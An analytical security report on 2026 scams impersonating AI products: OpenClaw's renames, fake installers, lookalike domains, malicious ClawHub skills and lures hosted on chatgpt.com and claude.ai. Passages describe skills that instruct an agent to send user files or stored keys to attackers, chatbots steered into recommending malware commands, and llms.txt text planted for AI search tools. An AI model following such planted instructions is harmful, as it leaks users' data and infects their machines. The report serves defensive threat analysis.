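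The best-known CLAWD token reached a market capitalisation of about $16 million. On 27 January, Steinberger wrote on X that he would never issue a coin and that any project naming him as a coin's owner was a scam. CryptoNewz reports that the token's market capitalisation then fell from roughly $8 million to under $800,000. MEXC's figure of $8.48 million from the same day is consistent with that starting value. The token had therefore lost about half its peak value before the denial, so the common claim that Steinberger's post wiped out $16 million overstates its effect. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reports that the price fell 96% in 24 hours and describes this as the usual pattern of a pump-and-dump.

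Nobody has established how much the insiders made. Binns writes that scammers "banked millions" but gives no evidence. Market capitalisation does not measure takings, as the DeepSeek tokens showed. The $17 million in trading volume that MEXC reported does not measure them either, because it counts the same coins each time they changed hands.

As with the DeepSeek tokens, the collapse after the denial does not show whether buyers had thought the coin was official. The traders who messaged Steinberger knew that he had not launched their tokens, because they were asking him to adopt them. They sent him token addresses and urged him to claim a share of the trading fees, which would have made him look like a partner. Other promoters tried to deceive people. Moltbot's history page describes fake GitHub profiles whose owners posed as "Head of Engineering at Clawdbot" to advertise tokens. The captured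 @clawdbot name was used for the same purpose, but how many people bought because of it is unknown.

### Why a new name helps impostors

The name Clawdbot kept much of its value after the project dropped it. People following guides, videos and news articles from January still looked for Clawdbot, and the links led wherever the old addresses and accounts now pointed. The new name had no such history, so search engines and users had as little information about it as they had about Clawdbot at the first launch.

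The heading of the project's GitHub page still read Clawdbot more than ten hours after the announcement of the name change on X. A careful user who compared the two that afternoon would have found different names on two genuine sources.

People who have heard that Clawdbot became Moltbot overnight are less likely to distrust an unfamiliar name, because another small change of spelling or web address is easy to believe. On the first day, Steinberger was already warning of "20 scam variations" of @moltbot.

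In the later version of its official history, OpenClaw wrongly reports that bots captured @openclaw on 27 January. The project did not adopt that name until three days later, and it secured the account itself. Somebody seems to have replaced the old names throughout the page automatically. A user who checked the documentation before trusting @openclaw could conclude that the genuine account belonged to scammers.

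The name change directly caused only the loss of the account names. The tokens had appeared before it. The name changes in December did no harm, which suggests that a new name attracts impostors only when a product already has an audience.

### The second change

Steinberger made the second change because he disliked "Moltbot". Anthropic did not ask for it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*, although Tenable lists it as another trademark rebrand. This time Steinberger chose when to change the name and could prepare.

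He had someone research trademarks, and he called Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to ask whether "OpenClaw" was acceptable. He and a few contributors then listed every name they needed to secure. He bought domains, though not the .com address. He also paid X $10,000 for a business account so that he could claim @openclaw, a registered handle that had been unused since 2016. A coding agent spent about ten hours replacing the old name throughout the program.

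The group kept the plan secret. Steinberger invented decoy names and kept searching X for mentions of the real one. He asked GitHub to switch everything at once, but that did not happen, so he changed the names there first. The edit that put "OpenClaw" at the top of the project's page dates from nearly two hours before the team gathered, which suggests they had it ready in advance. According to OpenClaw's history page, the move took three hours and included the GitHub and X names and the npm packages.

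The preparation kept strangers from taking any of these names, but other kinds of impersonation continued. Nobody can reserve the name of a token, and within minutes of the announcement someone had launched an $OPENCLAW token on Pump.fun, using artwork the project had released 20 minutes earlier. Business-verified accounts on X promoted the token.

Steinberger also said that someone had copied the project's website and was using the copy to spread malware. The transcript gives the address he could not obtain as OpenClaw.AI, which must be a mistake because the project had that address. He probably meant a variant of one of the older names.

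Scammers also ran two schemes that did not need a name Steinberger had released. On 30 January, an account used the official GitHub page to promote a trading assistant hosted under "molt-bot", the second discarded name with a hyphen added. Huntress later connected the account to a fake installer and thinks the assistant probably contained malware, but its page was gone before anyone could check. Fake OpenClaw installers for Windows were online from 2 February until about 10 February, according to Malwarebytes.

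The comparison between the two name changes relies largely on what Steinberger himself has said. It is also unclear which parts of the plan helped, because he had more time and helpers for the second change, committed more money, and avoided the mistake on GitHub. Secrecy may have mattered less than having somebody ready for each account.

### The clone with clean code

On 29 January, between the two changes, Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) described a more elaborate imitation. It used three lookalike domains: moltbot[.]you, clawdbot[.]you and clawbot[.]ai. Steinberger had not been allowed to use the spelling "Clawbot". A polished website offered downloads, tutorials and answers to common questions, and its "View on GitHub" links led to a copy of the project in a stranger's account.

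The site's operator used the real project's reputation to gain trust. The page advertised more than 61,500 GitHub stars that belonged to the real project. The copy had almost none, although its total was rising while Malwarebytes was investigating. Hidden data that search engines use to identify a page's author listed Steinberger and linked to his real profiles. The site also carried a warning about fake crypto tokens. Some of its links went to the genuine documentation and downloads, so a visitor who tested one or two could have been reassured.

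Malwarebytes then read the copied code without running it. It found no password theft, hidden code, cryptocurrency mining or suspicious network connections. The program worked the same way as the original.

The company concluded that the operator was preparing a supply-chain attack, in which a harmful update reaches people through software they already trust. A user would install the clean copy and connect it to AI services and messaging accounts. Weeks later, a routine update would add code that stole the keys to those services or took control of the computer. The attack would be effective because users have already given the AI agent the access a thief would want.

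The plan is plausible, but the evidence shows only the deception. Malwarebytes writes that "the absence of malware is the strategy", but by that reasoning any clean copy of a popular program would be evidence of a future attack. Open-source licences generally allow copying, and the operator of a site that ranks well in searches could use it to sell advertising or hosting, or sell the domain once it has visitors. The false authorship makes an innocent fan site unlikely, but it does not show what the operator intended. The proposed updates through npm would also require the operator to control a package there, and Malwarebytes does not report finding one.

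Malwarebytes sells software that blocks such sites, but it acknowledged that the harmful update might never arrive. No one seems to have publicly reported such an update since. The malicious copy Steinberger mentioned in the interview could have been this site at a later stage, but he gave too little detail to identify it. The clone is therefore a confirmed impersonation, but its purpose is unknown.

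### Domain names containing "claw" and "agent"

The second change also set off a rush for domain names. ABTdomain's *AI Domain Registration Trends* examined 38.6 million .com names registered over 63 weeks from March 2025 to May 2026. The company used a program to split each name into words, then counted the names containing "claw", "agent" or "ai". ABTdomain sells domain data and argues in the study that registrations are an early signal of market trends, so it has an interest in striking results.

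Registrations of domain names containing "claw" rose from almost none to hundreds a day when the project became OpenClaw on 30 January. ABTdomain writes that this happened "within hours", but its published daily totals can show only that the rise began the same day. The sales of VideoClaw.com for $20,000 on 6 March and OpenClaw.org for $55,000 on 10 March prompted further waves of registrations. The second domain was the project's exact name with a different ending, and the study does not identify its buyer.

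Google searches for "openclaw" did not begin to rise until days after the registrations. ABTdomain takes this to mean that speculators act before the public takes an interest. That is true of the new word, but the agent was already famous, and people had been looking for it as Clawdbot and Moltbot. The buyers quickly noticed a new name for something popular, but they had not predicted its popularity.

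The low count before 30 January is also odd because "clawdbot" begins with "claw" and had been in the news for days. The program may have treated "clawd" as a separate word, so the study cannot show whether the second name attracted more buyers than the first. The study also covers only .com names without hyphens or digits, which excludes the three domains in the Malwarebytes case and many typical download sites.

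To estimate how many buyers wanted to resell, ABTdomain checked whether each new domain name pointed to one of three companies that park domains or offer them for sale. It also checked for three services that commonly support working websites.

| Names containing | For sale | Set up with a common web service |
|---|---|---|
| "claw" | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| "agent" | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| "ai" | 5.6% | 16.4% |
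| All .com names in the study | 2.2% | 14.2% |

"Claw" names were about five times as likely as the average new name to be for sale immediately. The true share of resellers is probably higher, because many use other companies or wait before advertising a name.

Weekly registrations of domain names containing "agent" peaked in early March 2026 at just over three times their level in the first week of the study, then settled at about 1.7 times. Total .com registrations rose by only about a quarter between March 2025 and March 2026, so general growth explains little of the peak. OpenClaw may not explain much of it either, because the increase began in mid-January, before either change of name, and other companies were releasing agents at the same time. An earlier spike, after OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, faded within weeks. In some weeks a single registrar sold more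 than 40% of the "agent" names, which ABTdomain considers consistent with organised speculation.

These figures are evidence of speculation but a very poor measure of fraud. About three quarters of the "claw" names fell into neither category in the table, and ABTdomain did not examine the content at any of them. Phishing sites and legitimate businesses can use the same web services.

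## Fake installers for new models and agents, 2026

Much of the malware that used AI brands in 2026 came in fake installers. Attackers hosted many of these on GitHub or on a web host's own domain, so they did not need to buy a lookalike domain. AI agents suit this fraud because people often get them from code repositories, install them by pasting a command, and give them keys to other accounts.

The command is usually a single line that the user copies from a web page into the terminal, a window for typed instructions. It downloads a program and runs it immediately. Push Security's *InstallFix* says senior engineers used to warn beginners never to do this, because it lets a website run any code on their computer. Popular programming tools have since made it the standard installation method, and AI tools have brought it to people who cannot read the line they are pasting, so their only protection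 is being on the right website.

Code repositories can mislead even people who read the code. On GitHub, a developer can attach finished programs to a "release", and these need not match the code shown in the repository. The fake OpenClaw installer of February 2026 took most of its visible code from moltworker, a genuine project by the internet company Cloudflare. Huntress found that this code was unrelated to the programs offered for download, so inspecting it would not have shown a user what those programs did.

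A compromised agent is especially valuable to attackers because of the keys it stores. The settings of a genuine OpenClaw installation contain passwords and API keys, which are codes that let a program use an account. Unit 42 points out that a malicious add-on can also act through the accounts the agent is already signed in to. But someone who ran a fake installer usually had no working agent. The malware took browser passwords and logged-in sessions, much as it would have if disguised as a game or video editor. Agent keys were at risk mainly when the victim already used the real product.

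### DeepSeek V4, 24 April 2026

DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Within hours, someone had created a GitHub organisation named DeepSeek-V4 and was offering two downloads there. Microsoft reconstructed the case and gives the following sequence, without exact clock times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Microsoft first sees the loader, a program that installs other malware |
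| 24 April | DeepSeek previews V4 |
| Within hours | The attacker builds the organisation, repository and download page in about 45 minutes |
| About four hours later | Microsoft's security software records the first download by a victim |
| 26 April | New versions of both downloads appear under the same file names |
| 28 April | The repository has 91 stars and 27 forks (copies in other accounts) |

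The 45 minutes are the time the attacker spent building the repository, not the time between DeepSeek's announcement and the arrival of malware. The attacker started building at some unstated point after the announcement, so the first recorded download came at least four hours after the announcement, and probably later. Someone without Microsoft's security software could have downloaded the file earlier without appearing in the company's data.

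Microsoft believes the attacker was following a rehearsed routine. The loader was at least twelve days old, so the attacker mainly had to make it look like DeepSeek's. The attacker copied the company's whale logo from its real repository for an older model, V2, and took a chart of benchmark scores from the V4 announcement. The scores were genuine, so they would have matched those in news reports.

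Each download was a compressed archive of about 102 MB containing a program that posed as DeepSeek's installer. The program installed Vidar, an infostealer, and possibly other malware. The attacker kept changing the archives' contents, which makes it harder for security software to recognise a known file.

A careful developer could have spotted the fraud, because the repository had no model code, a single author had made all nine edits in one burst, and the page named two different licences. The stars may have reassured people who did not look further, but Microsoft could not tell how many were genuine. It confirmed at least one infected computer but gave no total.

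### The missing official repository

DeepSeek had an official page for V4 on Hugging Face but no official repository for it on GitHub. Because the company had used GitHub for V2, people had good reason to look there.

On 28 April, Microsoft tried searches that an interested user might make. On GitHub, the malicious repository was the only result for "DeepSeek-V4 installer" and "DeepSeek V4 install", and the second of 169 results for "DeepSeek V4" alone. On Bing, it ranked first for "Deepseek v4 weights github" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model), above the official Hugging Face page. On Google, the repository and two of its forks took three of the top four places for the same search.

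Both web searches included the word "github", which favours GitHub pages, and Microsoft does not report what a plain search for "DeepSeek V4" returned on Google or Bing. The results therefore show that the fake ranked first in searches for something DeepSeek had not provided, but not that it outranked DeepSeek in general. The attacker had tagged the repository with phrases such as "deepseek-v4-download" and "deepseek-v4-installer", and no one else was competing for the word "installer".

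An official repository might have pushed the fake down the list, as a genuine Sora app might have done in countries where the App Store had only copies. But it would not have fully protected users, since Bing's AI had recommended the fake OpenClaw installer even though OpenClaw had a popular official repository.

The attacker also tried to reach people through AI-assisted search. The repository included a file named llms.txt, the name some websites give to a plain-text summary for language models. It repeated the main page's promotional text in a form that AI search tools could easily read and pass on. Microsoft considers the high rankings consistent with this design, but the searches it published were on GitHub, Bing and Google and included no chatbot answers. The file is good evidence of the attacker's intent, but there is no evidence that it brought in any victims.

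### One loader under many names

Microsoft found identical copies of the loader under file names that referred to GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Google's Gemma, the Chinese model Kimi and the AI agent Manus, among others. It matched the copies by their hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The loader was still circulating on 21 May, more than three weeks after Microsoft last saw the DeepSeek downloads on GitHub.

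Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* traces what seems to be the same operation back to February 2026. It found 38 differently named archives that together imitated more than 25 brands. They contained 22 variants of one program, TradeAI.exe, the original name of the file in the fake OpenClaw installer. The variants installed Vidar and GhostSocks, the traffic-routing tool from the same case, and shut down if they detected the kind of test machine that security researchers use.

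The clearest example of the operators quickly changing names came after Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of internal source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, on 31 March. By the next day, the operators were offering "leaked Claude Code" on GitHub, promising unlocked enterprise features, and their pages appeared near the top of Google's results. People searching for a leak do not expect an official source, so following the usual advice to download only from the developer would have meant giving up the search. Some victims may also have been reluctant to report the infection.

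Trend Micro found 104 repositories that had appeared within seven days of the leak and used related keywords. It confirmed that two were distributing malware. Many of the others were probably copies of the leaked code, which developers were sharing widely at the time. As with the ChatGPT domains, counting keyword matches would have greatly overstated the fraud, although Trend Micro may have missed some malicious repositories.

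Jai Minton of Huntress told IT Brew that attackers make their malware look like OpenClaw, Claude "or whatever the hot tool of the day is". The DeepSeek and Claude Code lures fit that description. Other names in Trend Micro's list had no obvious connection to recent news, including a voice changer, a program for preparing 3D prints and a tool for unlocking iPhones. The operators therefore seem to target whatever software people are searching for, which includes major releases that cause a sudden rise in searches and free or forbidden software that people look for all year.

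The number of operators is less clear. Trend Micro thinks the same people were probably behind the whole campaign, whereas Microsoft describes a wider "ecosystem". Several groups could have bought the loader from one supplier. Either way, the business did not depend on any single brand. If DeepSeek had postponed V4, the loader would probably have carried another name that week, though it might have reached fewer victims because that name might have attracted fewer searches.

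The fake OpenClaw installers followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. GitHub removed the first one within eight hours of Huntress's report, but a near-copy appeared under a new account the next day, 11 February. Another account had been offering a fake "SimpleClaw" since 4 February. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* reports that the real repository had about 265,000 stars by 5 March.

Netskope's *OpenClaw's Hologram* describes another fake installer, which sent each victim's username and internet address to a Telegram channel. It used Stealth Packer, a malware-hiding tool that Huntress first named in the February case. The two cases may be linked, but criminals sell and share such tools.

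Some attackers invented an AI product instead of imitating a real one. In March, Microsoft saw a campaign that offered visitors to free film-streaming sites an "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" that would supposedly help them watch high-quality video. The lure depended on a general interest in AI and free films. The program had a valid digital signature, obtained by fraud, which made it look trustworthy to Windows until Microsoft revoked the certificate.

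### Installation guides that install malware

Push Security introduced the name InstallFix in March 2026 for fake installation guides that persuade people to run a harmful command. The technique is a variant of ClickFix, in which a web page shows a false error message or a fake "prove you are human" test, with instructions to paste in a command to continue. According to Sophos, an InstallFix page instead shows a polished guide with numbered steps. The attacker does not need to invent a problem, because the visitor already wants to install something.

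In the campaign Push Security described, victims searched Google for "Claude Code" or "Claude Code install" and clicked an advertisement above the genuine result. It led to an almost exact copy of Anthropic's installation page, including the logo and menu. The only important difference was the installation command, which fetched Amatera, an infostealer that its makers rent out by subscription, from the attacker's server. Clicking anything else on the page took visitors to Anthropic's real site, so someone who had just infected their computer could carry on without noticing anything unusual.

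Push Security lists 18 addresses for these copied pages. Fifteen are subdomains of ordinary hosting services run by Cloudflare, Squarespace and Tencent, so a search of newly registered domains would have missed them. Five of the 18 addresses look like random typing and do not contain "Claude". Search engines often omit the subdomain when they display an advertisement's address, so a convincing name may have added little.

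The campaign also suggests that impostors can succeed even when a product is no longer new to search engines. Claude Code had been available for a year, and Google could presumably identify its official page, but the attackers paid to appear above it. By 16 March, Push Security had found similar pages for NotebookLM, Google's research and note-taking tool. About a month after the first report, Expel's *InstallFix* described fake Claude Code guides as commonplace.

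Attackers also mixed these methods. Sophos found that the infrastructure behind fake Claude guides delivered another infostealer through an ordinary ClickFix page with a fake human-verification test. Other fakes offered an archive named "Claude Setup" or an altered copy of the Claude program instead of a command to paste.

### The backdoor named Beagle

The most elaborate fake Claude site that Sophos found used a downloaded installer, so it was not a case of InstallFix. Sophos's *Donuts and Beagles* describes a simple imitation of Anthropic's website at claude-pro[.]com, which probably drew visitors through malicious advertising. The site offered "Claude-Pro Relay", a product the attacker had made up. As with the DeepSeek installer, there was no genuine version for a cautious visitor to compare it with.

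The download was an archive of about 505 MB. Its installer placed three files in the Windows Startup folder, whose contents run automatically when a user logs in. The first was a genuine updater for G DATA antivirus software, with a valid signature. The second was a malicious file named after a component that the updater normally loads, and the third contained encrypted code. When the updater started, it loaded the malicious file from its own folder. This technique, called DLL sideloading, helps attackers because the program that Windows starts is legitimate.

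The false component then decrypted the third file and ran the code in memory. This loaded a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider continuing access to a computer. Sophos found no earlier public description of it and named it Beagle. Its operator could run commands, browse folders, and upload, download or delete files. The backdoor was relatively simple, with only eight commands.

Other researchers had suspected the malware was PlugX, an older family that attackers have delivered in a very similar way, including with the same G DATA updater, but Sophos found a different final program. It thinks the attackers may have replaced PlugX with a new tool or copied another group's method. Files from February, March and April 2026 contained the same encryption key, which suggests that someone had been developing the code for some time. Sophos does not think the key is enough to prove that one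 group made all the files, and it does not name a culprit.

### Impersonation among OpenClaw's add-ons

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills". A skill is mainly a text file of instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts attached. People publish skills on ClawHub, a public registry. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early February 2026, a publisher needed only such a text file and an account more than a week old.

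Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious. One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of these. The post's narrator is "Alex", an OpenClaw agent that took part in the audit, but Koi researcher Oren Yomtov verified each finding.

The attackers disguised most of the ClawHavoc skills as useful tools, such as crypto wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and connections to Google's office software. Each had a professional-looking description that listed an "openclaw-agent" utility as a prerequisite. To get it, Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, and Mac users had to paste in a script. Both led to malware. The password prevented antivirus scanners from looking inside the archive. The attackers had in effect put a fake installation guide inside an add-on, where the reader had already decided to trust the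 product.

Koi also counted 29 skills that imitated ClawHub's own name and called them typosquats. It lists 28 names, of which only three are misspellings and 22 are the correct name followed by random characters. As with lookalike domains, the attackers relied much more on the correct name than on typing errors.

A few skills tried to steal the agent's own secrets. One posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its keys, and sent the contents to an outside address. An agent's access to other accounts matters most in these attacks, because the victim already has a working agent with keys in it.

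Counts of malicious skills vary widely:

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (under 8%) |
| Bitdefender, early February, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills; number not given | About 17% |
| Antiy CERT, by 5 February, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | Not given | At least 1,184 |

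Antiy's figure is higher than the one Koi published eleven days later. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, but its published summary does not explain the difference. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar concentration in a set of 703 malicious ClawHub skills. One crypto-theft campaign made up 35% of them, and a single account published 78% of that campaign's skills. The percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on how many skills a few accounts published, and are a poor guide to how many victims installed them.

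The best evidence of systematic brand impersonation comes from two other registries, which list skills for coding agents such as Claude Code. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. They searched them for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 candidates in isolated test environments, and confirmed 157 (0.16% of the total) as malicious. One publisher had made 85 of these from a template, each imitating a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including the promise "Your credentials, your choice", while their instructions downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server.

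The total of 157 is low partly because the test was strict. A skill counted only if it misbehaved within a minute of starting and both reviewers agreed that it was malicious. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93% contained triggers that never fired during the test. Some of these triggers may be harmless, but the true number of malicious skills could be far higher.

One of the confirmed skills was a copy of a legitimate presentation tool. Its text was 98.3% identical to the original's, but the attacker had added three lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that sent the user's files to a stranger. The Moltbot clone from January contained no harmful code when Malwarebytes examined it, but an equally small change could have made it dangerous.

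Users have little help in telling such copies apart. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June. About 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments. About 58% of the skills with readable text showed signs of running commands on the user's computer, which is normal for agent add-ons and not evidence of malice.

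ClawHub's three automated scanners were of limited use. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting the sample, they estimated that the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed a closer look and the worst caught 22%. That category is much broader than malware, and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive. The results show that a scanner's approval was unreliable, but they do not measure the rate of malicious or impersonating skills.

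### The fake trading agent

*Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 17 September 2026) describes a campaign that the computer maker HP caught between April and June. The attackers built a website, tradingclaw[.]pro, for an agent that would supposedly trade cryptocurrency around the clock. The name resembled that of a well-known AI assistant, evidently OpenClaw, but the attackers did not need to copy a real trading product. They targeted people who look for AI agents through search results and advertisements.

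The download used the same kind of trick as the Beagle installer. A file named "Trading Agent" was a genuine Microsoft program, so Windows trusted it, but it loaded a malicious file stored beside it. This started Needle Stealer, which looked for any of seven crypto wallets that run as browser extensions, including MetaMask and Coinbase Wallet. If it found one, it closed the browser and replaced the wallet with an altered copy.

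When the victim next opened the wallet, the copy asked for the password as usual and sent it to the attackers, who could then take the funds. The scam therefore relied on two impersonations, an invented agent that only had to get the victim to run a download once and a false wallet that had to pass for a program the victim already knew.

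## Scams hosted on AI companies' own sites, mid to late 2026

People looking for an AI product are often told to check the web address before they trust a page. By mid-2026 this advice had become less reliable, because the first page a victim saw was sometimes on chatgpt.com or claude.ai. AI services let users publish material on their sites, so the domain shows which company runs the site but not who wrote the page.

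Scammers have used three publishing features. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can share a conversation through a public link. Claude users can also publish an "artifact", a web page or small program that Claude made. ChatGPT users can build a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot with its own name and instructions. GitHub and the app stores have a similar weakness, but most of their users know that outsiders publish there. Many ChatGPT users probably don't know that a page on its site can be a stranger's work.

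### Shared conversations as false guides

In December 2025, a Mac user searched for a way to clear disk space and found a conversation on ChatGPT's real site. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* explains that an attacker had steered the chatbot into recommending a harmful "fix", then shared the conversation. It told readers to paste a command into the terminal, which installed AMOS, an infostealer for Macs. The victim did not have to visit any other website. A similar conversation was on Grok's site.

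Huntress says the conversations appeared high in Google's results because search rankings had been manipulated, but Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that the victim clicked a sponsored link. According to Engadget, the link stayed on Google for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings. Huntress does not mention any action by OpenAI or Grok's owner, xAI.

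This attacker exploited trust in a chatbot's advice rather than posing as an AI company. The same was true of a harmful Claude artifact that drew more than 15,600 views, according to Rescana's *Claude LLM Artifacts Exploited to Distribute Mac Infostealer Malware*. The artifact targeted people searching for technical tools such as Homebrew, which installs software on Macs.

By May 2026, scammers were using shared conversations to imitate AI products too. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes one operation that bought Google ads aimed at people looking for Claude, ChatGPT's coding tool Codex and similar software. The ads first led to fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free hosting service. From 6 May they led to shared conversations on claude.ai, which told Mac users to paste in a command that installed the infostealer MacSync.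 Many of these conversations seemed to come from "Apple Support" because the attackers had chosen that as their display name on Claude, according to *Hackers Abuse Shared Claude Chats and Google Ads to Deploy MacSync Stealer* by Cyber Security News, which cites the security firm Zscaler.

Trend Micro calls the move to claude.ai a significant escalation, but its own figures show no rise in traffic afterwards:

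| Period in 2026 | Where the pages were | Recorded visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 April | GitLab Pages | 753 | 126 |
| 14–21 April | GitLab Pages | 246 | 31 |
| 22–28 April | GitLab Pages | 652 | 93 |
| 29 April–5 May | GitLab Pages | 248 | 35 |
| 6–14 May | Almost all on claude.ai | 294 | 33 |
| 21 May–14 June | claude.ai | 337 | 13 |

The decline does not show that the new method failed, because traffic depends heavily on how many advertisements the operators bought and how long Google left them up. Visitors may have been more willing to follow instructions on a genuine site. Trend Micro counted visits and does not report how many people ran the command, though it calls the visitors "victims".

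Even with the lure on a trusted domain, the command still had to fetch MacSync from the attackers' own server, and security software can block that connection or detect the malware itself. Trend Micro is therefore too pessimistic in writing that defenders have no automated control left at that point. Sophos similarly argues, about fake AI software in general, that existing defences are designed to deal with malware.

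After Trend Micro reported the conversations, Anthropic disabled them and banned the accounts responsible. It also began adding protections to the sharing feature.

*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes another group that published a false outage notice on chatgpt.com, blaming heavy traffic and inviting visitors to download the desktop app. The group wrote the page's code and used ChatGPT's display feature to show it. Two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", were the only obvious signs that it was not a system message. The download button took visitors to a copy of OpenAI's download page at openew[.]app. Automated scanners that opened the same address were served the website of a virtual reality company.

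Some victims had misspelled the product's name when searching for it, typing "chatgo" or "cvhatgpt". Typing errors were of little use to the people who registered ChatGPT domains in 2023, but in this campaign a misspelled search could bring up an advertisement for the correct domain. The campaign was still running when Maharaj published the findings on 29 May. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team described the same trick in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026).

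### The Claude artifact of July 2026

On 21 and 22 July, people who searched Bing for "Claude Desktop app" saw several malicious advertisements. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that one of them opened an artifact on the real claude.ai that was made to look like the download page for Anthropic's desktop app.

The domain was genuine, and the page carried the notice that Anthropic puts on every artifact page: "Content is user-generated and unverified." Anthropic does not check artifacts before users publish them, according to Huntress, which investigated the case. A visitor who had just clicked an advertisement for an official download may not have read the notice or understood that "user" meant a stranger.

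Clicking "Download" took victims from Anthropic's site through several outside domains, including claude.ai.download-app[.]us. That address starts with "claude.ai", a trick called levelsquatting, so anyone who glanced at the address bar during the redirect could still have seen the real site's name. The downloaded file installed SectopRAT, a remote access trojan, which is malware that lets an outsider control the computer. It also collected passwords, payment card details and files.

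Huntress found infections at at least 29 organisations, and the artifact had more than 7,100 views. These figures don't give a success rate, because the views may include researchers and automated scanners, and Huntress sees only the computers it monitors.

Anthropic removed the artifact on 22 July, after Huntress reported it. But Huntress kept seeing infections from one of the outside domains used in the redirect through August. The operators had presumably found other ways to send people there. They had also hidden the addresses of their control servers in transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, where no hosting company can delete them.

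The same operator had been active since at least May 2025 and had distributed a fake installer for Docker Desktop, a programming tool, in April 2026. Like the group behind the fake DeepSeek and OpenClaw installers, it was an established operation that changed which product it imitated.

### "Plus 5.6"

In September 2026, some people who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw a sponsored link to "Plus 5.6", an attacker's custom GPT on the real chatgpt.com. *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the chatbot gave essentially the same reply whatever the user typed. According to *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026), this reply was a "Service Availability Notice", which claimed that the model had limited availability on the "primary domain" and offered a link to a "backup domain".

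That link took the victim from OpenAI's site to a page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder, so this page was also hosted by a company the victim would recognise. It imitated a Cloudflare security check and told visitors to prove they were human by pasting a command into Windows. This was an ordinary ClickFix attack. The command installed a program with a valid signature from the camera maker Canon, and that program then loaded a remote access trojan that could record from the computer's camera and microphone.

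The name "Plus 5.6" was plausible because OpenAI's customers already knew both parts of it. "Plus" is a paid ChatGPT plan, and "5.6" looked like a model number in the same series as GPT-5.5. Plans and models are separate, and a subscriber to one plan can use several models, but someone who did not follow OpenAI's products closely could easily have taken "Plus 5.6" for the latest version available to paying customers. The attacker did not need to put "ChatGPT" in the name because the site already displayed the brand.

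Imitators had used the ChatGPT Plus name before, including whoever bought the batch of "chatgptplus" domains. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails from May 2026 that asked people to update their payment method to keep their "ChatGPT Plus" working. The links led to pages that collected card details. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day.

Even security researchers can find it hard to tell real product names from invented ones. Trend Micro lists "Claude Desktop LM", a name used in the spring advertising campaign, among Anthropic's products. The same operators used an address containing "chatgpt-codex-lm", so "LM" was probably a technical-sounding ending they added to several brands. By September 2026, ChatGPT was almost four years old and its main address was well known, but its plans and models still changed often enough for an invented name to pass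 as a new release.

Few people may have fallen for "Plus 5.6" itself. Palmer attributes at least 40 infections to the campaign. Zorz (2026), in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT*, quotes Huntress more precisely as saying that at least 40 incidents came from the Google Sites page, but that it could confirm a custom GPT as the starting point in only two. The other victims may have reached the page by another route or left no record of how they got there.

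OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, after Huntress reported it. Two days later, researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign. When Zorz checked it on 29 September, it was still online but no longer led to the harmful page. Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* credits a different company, Island, with discovering Google ads that led to custom GPTs, so at least two research teams seem to have found this method.

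### Advertisements aimed at advertisers

Most of these lures depended on paid advertisements, so accounts that can buy advertising are valuable to scammers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used fake advertisements imitating these products to steal such accounts. The attackers collected advertisers' login details and their multi-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes meant to prevent someone from logging in with only a stolen password. These codes usually expire quickly, so a thief has to enter them on the real site almost immediately.

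Someone who takes over an established advertiser's account can run ads in that business's name and at its expense. Maharaj also connects stolen advertising accounts with the supply of malicious ads. One successful scam could therefore help pay for the next, but it is not known what the thieves did with the accounts they took in October.

### Web addresses that AI models invent

An AI model can also send people to an impostor's site even if no one has published a lure. If a user asks for a company's billing page, the model may give a plausible address on an unregistered domain. A scammer who registers that domain could receive visits from anyone who follows the same answer. Unit 42 calls this "phantom squatting", after "slopsquatting", the practice of registering software package names that a model has invented.

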